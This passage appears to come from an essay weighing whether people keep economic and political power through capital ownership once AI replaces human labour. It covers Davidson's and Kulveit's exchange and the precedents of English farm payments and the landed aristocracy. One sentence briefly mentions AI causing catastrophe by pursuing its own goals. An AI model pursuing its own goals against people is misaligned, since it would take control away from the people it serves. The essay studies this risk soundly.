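Davidson's main reply to Kulveit is that, even if nobody works, people own the world's capital, and AI systems that follow their owners' wishes could invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems should push their pay down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Davidson does expect most people to lose power, but to a small number of investors, executives and officials, who would have no reason to give it up to machines. If developers can make AI do what people want, Davidson thinks everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as a few people ending up with nearly all of it or AI causing a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals.

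Kulveit answered that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Once people have no wages, their whole income depends on the state's willingness to protect property or collect taxes for them. They may also own things in name only, much as Britain's tax authority collects revenue on behalf of a king who has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. Owning a share of the whole economy is also difficult when most growth comes from new companies. Another reply to Davidson pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

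Davidson responded that property already depends entirely on the state, and that people with AI advisers could find good investments much as venture capital funds do now. The first point is true, but this dependence matters more for people who cannot work. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that workers who lose their savings can start again, while people who live only on capital may never recover. Still, he concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small share of the economy's income forever.

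English farming offers some evidence for Davidson's view. Farmers are losing their unconditional payments but will keep any land they own. Property has lasted better there than yearly payments, which a legislature can stop with one law. The farm record also fits Davidson's prediction that power would become more concentrated, since large farms gain far more from support than small farms or hired workers do.

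Davidson suggests spreading ownership more widely by having the government tax AI and give everyone some of the money, on condition that they invest it and spend only the interest. Eventually people would have incomes that did not need a new vote every year. The EU's payments based on past entitlements were a weak version of this, because governments could still trim them or attach conditions. The plan would probably work better the sooner people saw the investments as private property rather than a benefit.

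Duvenaud's precedent is the English landed aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. If landowners hold 80% of a country's wealth, and their property grows 1% a year while total wealth grows 3%, then after a century they are 2.7 times as rich but their share has fallen to 11%. The aristocracy is a better test of Davidson's argument than farmers are, because aristocrats had capital and control of the state and never depended on their own work. Their decline suggests that capital can preserve a comfortable life for longer than it preserves power. Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's paper, adds that few people regret this decline, since individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off and most other people gained.

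The precedent has its own weaknesses. Aristocrats lost power to industrialists and voters, who had ambitions of their own, while AI systems that did as their owners asked would not be rivals in the same sense. Old elites also did not always lose power peacefully. A commenter on Davidson's essay objects to Kulveit's use of the British monarchy on these grounds, because Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later kings gave up their remaining powers without a fight.
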